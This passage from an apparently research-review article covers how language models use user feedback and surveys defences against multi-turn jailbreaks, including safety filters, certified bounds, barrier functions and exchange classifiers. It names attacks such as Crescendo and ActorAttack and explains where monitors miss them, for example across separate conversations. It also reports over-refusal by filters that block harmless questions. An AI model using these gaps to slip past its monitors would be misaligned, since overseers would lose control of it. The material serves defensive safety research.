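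Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, which is the score a model would get if it used all the feedback it received. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below their targets on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When o4-mini classified the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved, it attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the test, to Claude's failure to use clear feedback, and most of the rest to flaws in the feedback.

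Specific comments helped much more than simply saying an answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with specific comments and about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. That is a difference of only eight problems on a 30-problem test, but specific comments also led to better results on the other tests.

Some of the models' resistance to feedback was repetition of wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, they could have eliminated each rejected option until only the right one was left, but they often returned to the same one or two choices. Jiang and colleagues improved accuracy by generating 25 answers at a time and discarding any already marked wrong, but it still stayed below the targets. A model's initial confidence and its familiarity with the subject didn't explain which corrections failed.

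In both studies, the critic may have supplied knowledge that a better first prompt could also have contained. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) comes closer to the ordinary case, in which the user's advantage is knowing what they want. Models revised the same flawed responses with and without the user's feedback. On naturalistic examples, the larger model fixed what the user had complained about 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without, while the smaller model did so 53% of the time with feedback and 26% without. Each model made only one revision either way, so extra attempts can't explain the gain. The larger model could guess most of the complaints on its own and needed feedback mainly for the rest.

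None of these experiments includes a first prompt that contains the same information as the later corrections, though such a prompt would often be impractically long.

### Correcting or restarting

When a conversation goes wrong, the user can correct the model in the same conversation or start a new one with a better prompt. Laban and colleagues tested one kind of correction on four of their tasks. After a gradual conversation failed, the user told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, restated all the requirements in one list, and asked it to try again.

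| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenated | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| Gradual | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| Gradual, then full restatement | 76.6% | 66.5% |

From these figures, the restatement rescued about 43% of GPT-4o's failed conversations (17.5 of the 40.9 points lost). Sending the same list in a fresh conversation would have rescued at least 78%. A fresh attempt fails only 9.1% of the time, so even if all of those failures fell on tasks where the conversation had also failed, the restart would recover 31.8 of the 40.9 points. The same calculation for GPT-4o mini gives 32% for the restatement and at least 69% for the restart. Both options use one more message with the same requirements, so the failed conversation itself seems to have held the models back.

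Restarting makes more sense when the user can now state the whole request and no longer needs the old drafts, especially if the user has changed their mind several times or the model keeps repeating a rejected answer. It also makes sense when the prompt was already complete and the failure may have been bad luck, because generating another answer takes little effort if the user can recognise a good one.

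Correcting a draft makes more sense than starting again when most of it is right and the user can point to a specific fault, because a new attempt might fix that fault but introduce others. This probably applies to code, since Li and colleagues found that scores on coding tasks fell when they removed the model's earlier replies. Correction can also work better than a long first prompt when the user recognises what they want only after seeing a draft, as often happens with tone or style. However, in the formality experiment, two of the three models did better with worked examples in the first message than with several rounds of correction, so a user who already has good examples is probably better off starting with them.

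Users can also combine the two approaches. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to list all the user's requirements, then starting a new conversation with that list. The user then keeps what they learned from the drafts, but the drafts are no longer in the context. The user should check the list first, because it may include assumptions the model made and requirements the user has since dropped.

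## Defences that follow the whole conversation

The company running a chat model can read the transcript, just as an attacker can. At each turn it can let a reply through, refuse, redirect the conversation or end it, which makes it a second controller of the same system. It also has more information than an attacker, because it knows the system prompt, can measure the model's activations, and can check a draft reply before the user receives it. *One Turn Too Late* describes a defence that checks these drafts to find the earliest turn at which delivering the reply would give the user enough to carry out something harmful.

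*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) models the defender as a safety filter, a device from control engineering with three parts. A monitor rates each action that the model proposes, a fallback policy supplies a safer one, and a rule determines when to switch. Ideally, the monitor identifies the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which some policy could avoid failure indefinitely. A car going too fast to stop before a wall is already outside this set, although it hasn't hit anything.

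Pandya and colleagues studied simulated driving and online shopping, where refusing to act can itself cause an accident. When the failure is a prohibited text, refusing is nearly always safe, so the company can prevent the failure any time before it sends the text. But it is hard for the company to tell when to refuse without also refusing many harmless requests.

### Why single-prompt guarantees don't carry over

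Some methods can guarantee how a model responds to isolated prompts. *BEAVER* (2025), for example, computes firm bounds for each prompt and statistical ones for a whole distribution of prompts. But by the third turn of a conversation, the context contains two of the model's own replies and may be unlike anything in that distribution.

A guarantee for single replies would extend to a whole conversation if it covered every context the conversation could produce. If the probability of a prohibited reply is at most δ for every possible transcript, then by the earlier bound for successes at any turn, the risk over T turns is at most Tδ. For this bound to guarantee a total risk of at most 1% over ten turns, the model's failure rate in its worst context would have to be at most 0.1%.

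*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) shows that less demanding guarantees weaken quickly as a conversation gets longer. If each turn has at least a 95% chance of being safe, the guaranteed chance that the whole conversation is safe is 60% for ten turns and 8% for fifty. Liu, Chong and colleagues also prove that no better bound is possible without further assumptions, using a system in which every turn is an independent draw. A conversation in that system is exactly as risky as the same number of fresh prompts, so the guarantee weakens because the attacker gets more attempts, not because the attacker uses feedback.

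The bound improves if only a few turns are risky. In one of their examples, a 20-turn conversation stays within one type of dialogue for 17 turns, each at least 98% safe, and changes type three times, each change at least 70% safe. The guarantee is then 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 24%. Using 70% for all 20 turns would give less than 0.1%. But the improvement depends on something limiting how often an attacker can change the type of dialogue.

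Liu and colleagues also propose a condition called safety persistence. It requires that, with probability at least β, the conversation stays safe for another turn and keeps a fixed share of its distance from the unsafe region. The probability of k safe turns is then at least βᵏ. They present this as an improvement when β is greater than p, the worst-case probability of staying safe for one turn. But the condition includes staying safe, so under their definitions β can't exceed p, and βᵏ can't exceed the simpler bound pᵏ.

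For GPT-4o, the full method certified a 55% probability of safety over five turns and 32% over ten. In tests with Crescendo-style attacks, 78% of conversations stayed safe over five turns and 62% over ten. But the guarantee doesn't apply to Crescendo, because it covers only messages that differ from given reference messages by a few characters, and Crescendo uses entirely new ones.

### A learned boundary for dialogue

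Engineers sometimes keep a robot out of danger with a barrier function, which assigns a number to each state. For example, negative values can mark the safe states. The controller then allows only actions that keep the value negative, so a system that starts in a safe state never leaves the safe set. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, tried to build such a function for conversations.

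A transcript is too complicated to use directly, so they represent the conversation after turn k by a list of 768 numbers, xₖ. An existing language model converts each user message and each reply into similar lists, uₖ and zₖ, that reflect their meaning. Two small neural networks, f and g, then learn to predict how the conversation develops:

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), zₖ = g(xₖ, uₖ).

Another network predicts how a judge would score the next reply from 1 to 5, where only 5 counts as unsafe. Its output h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) is the predicted probability of an unsafe score minus that of the likeliest safe score, so a negative value means that the reply will probably be safe. The barrier function is the worst case over all plausible next messages,

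φ(x) = max h(x, u) + η,

where the maximum runs over u, and η is a safety margin that the company can adjust.

Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation never leaves the safe set if two conditions hold at every turn. First, φ must be negative in the current state, so no plausible message gets an unsafe reply at this turn. Second, φ must be negative in every state that a plausible message could lead to, so the next turn is safe too.

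In practice, nobody can list every plausible message, so the filter calculates h only for the message that has arrived and blocks it if h + η is zero or more. It also updates its state from the user's messages alone, so it can't detect when the model's actual reply differs from what f and g would predict.

Hu and colleagues trained the filter on conversations between GPT-3.5 Turbo and four automated attacks, then used it to protect other models. The table shows how often three multi-turn attacks succeeded without and with the filter. The last column shows what share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from the XSTest benchmark went unanswered.

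| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% | 0.4% → 2.6% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% → 4.0% | 35.0% → 15.0% | 32.5% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% → 11.0% | 37.0% → 30.0% | 25.0% → 13.5% | 3.5% → 7.4% |

The filter also worked against attacks missing from its training data. A version trained without ActorAttack and Opposite-day reduced their success rates on Llama 3 8B from just over 40% to 17.5% and 15%, respectively.

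XSTest understates how often the filter blocks harmless questions. On MMLU, a collection of ordinary exam questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 87.0% to 62.7% with η at 0.001, because the filter blocked more than a quarter of the questions that GPT-4o would have answered correctly, and blocked questions counted as wrong. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to general-knowledge questions that come without context and differ from the training data. With η at zero, the score was 85.1%, but Crescendo still succeeded 48.5% of the time. Hu and colleagues recommend setting η to 0.0005 as a compromise.

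The theorem describes the learned system. Its guarantee would apply to a real chat only if the networks f and g predicted the real model accurately, the safety predictor was right about the model's replies, and the attacks used in training included the worst message anyone could send. Hu and colleagues assume the last condition without proving it. Crescendo still succeeds in 15% to 30% of cases with the filter on, so at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

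Their adaptive test is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against a determined attacker. At each turn, the attacker sent whichever of three candidate messages the filter rated most dangerous, which an attacker trying to get past the filter would not do. With this method, Crescendo's success rate against the filtered GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 43.0% to 43.5%.

A proof about real conversations would also need an exact definition of a violation. *SpecGuard* (2026) argues that earlier defences lack one because they learn what counts as unsafe from examples. It proposes rules about the order of events in a conversation, which a program can check. *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies the barrier inside the model, adjusting its internal activations instead of blocking messages. The company can vary the strength of the adjustment.

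### Classifiers that read both sides

A filter that checks each message separately can approve every message while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe, as *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out. The obvious remedy is to judge each reply together with the conversation before it.

Anthropic's safeguards have moved towards following the whole conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, both trained on examples that a language model generated from written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

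The output classifier didn't receive the question, so it could miss a harmful answer that made sense only alongside it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply against the whole conversation while the model is still writing it. This took 50% more compute than the older design, so they added a lightweight first stage that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier.

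In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the model has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The Crescendo experiment on activations showed that earlier turns can make a prohibited reply look less harmful to a classifier trained only on single-turn exchanges, so probes like this one need training data with longer contexts.

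Red-teamers tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows how many strategies worked on more than five of the eight.

| Design | Computing cost compared with the older design | Strategies found | Queries refused in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
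| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is clear, but the evidence for greater security is weaker. If the first two designs were equally secure, chance alone would leave the exchange classifier with two or fewer of the 15 strategies about a quarter of the time. How much refusals fell also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original rate of 0.38%, but a later implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries.

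A refusal rate of 0.05% is low for a single message, but the chance of at least one error grows with each message, for ordinary users as well as for attackers. If errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. In practice, wrongful refusals probably affect mostly people with particular jobs. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

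Detectors that try to catch every kind of unsafe conversation make many more mistakes. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), a detector flagged 20.4% of 587 harmless conversations in a stress test. With its false-positive rate reduced to 4.9%, it caught only 18.1% of unsafe conversations. At those rates, if one conversation in a thousand were unsafe, a detector would flag about 270 harmless conversations for every unsafe one it caught. A company could reasonably use such a flag to trigger a closer check, but not to end the conversation.

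Early warnings are also unreliable. *PsychoPass* (2026) predicts from the first four turns whether a multi-turn attack will succeed, with a score of about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A standard safety classifier did no better than chance on the same turns. Waiting for more turns gives the defender better evidence but lets the attacker learn from more replies.

### Giving the attacker less to learn from

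A defender can also make feedback less useful to an attacker. In *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), Kaneko and Baldwin measured how many queries attackers needed when they could see different amounts of a model's output. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing the token probabilities as well cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Attacks that ignored the replies needed far more queries than those that adapted to them.

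Kaneko and Baldwin explain this with a bound on the number of queries, N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I, where ε is the acceptable error rate and I is the most information, in bits, that one reply can reveal about the attacker's target. As a general law this can't be right. A reply that fully reveals a yes-or-no fact carries one bit and leaves no error, yet for ε = 1% the formula demands seven such replies. Their version for a hidden text with K equally likely possibilities is sounder:

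N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I.

To identify which of 1,024 possible values a hidden setting has, with a 10% error rate, an attacker needs at least 8 replies that reveal one bit each, or 80 that reveal a tenth of a bit each.

A refusal that always uses the same words gives a controller very little information and, as the tutoring example showed, may not help it at all. However, gradual attacks rely mainly on replies that are not refusals, which still carry information. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) therefore extends the idea beyond refusals to the rest of the conversation, slowing suspicious exchanges and steering them towards safe answers.

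Legitimate users lose the same information. In the story example, someone who learned only that the first draft missed the target, and not in which direction, would succeed with probability 0.65 instead of 0.92. A nurse who gets an unexplained refusal can't tell whether to add context, reword the question or look elsewhere. Misdirection is worse than a refusal for people the system wrongly suspects, because they may not realise the answer is evasive. Hiding the model's reasoning makes it harder for users to find mistakes in it.

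Uninformative replies don't prevent an attacker from trying again, and even a small chance of success per attempt adds up. Random sampling can counteract steering, as Soatto and colleagues remark, but it also gives repeated attempts new chances to succeed. A limit on attempts caps this risk, but a limit on all messages would hurt people who are debugging a program or revising a text. It might also have to be strict. Under the simple bound of Liu and colleagues, if each turn is at least 95% safe, a 90% guarantee allows only two turns. Limiting the number of flagged messages affects far fewer people, though those whose work often triggers false alarms would still reach the limit first.

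Limits also fail if the defender can't connect the attempts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, distinguishes between defenders that inspect one turn, one whole conversation, or several conversations together. Only the last kind can detect adaptive prompt search, because each attempt starts a new conversation. Even within one conversation, a defender that reads only the final transcript misses refused messages the user has edited out, so it needs a separate record of them.

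Reviewing a whole account closes some of these gaps, but the company must store and link conversations that users may have considered separate, including private ones about health or work. Mistakes also have larger consequences, because a wrongly suspended account can cut users off from all their work rather than deny them a single reply. Several people may share an account, and a safety researcher's history can look much like an attacker's. An appeal to a human reviewer would correct some of these errors, but it takes time and means that another person reads the conversations.
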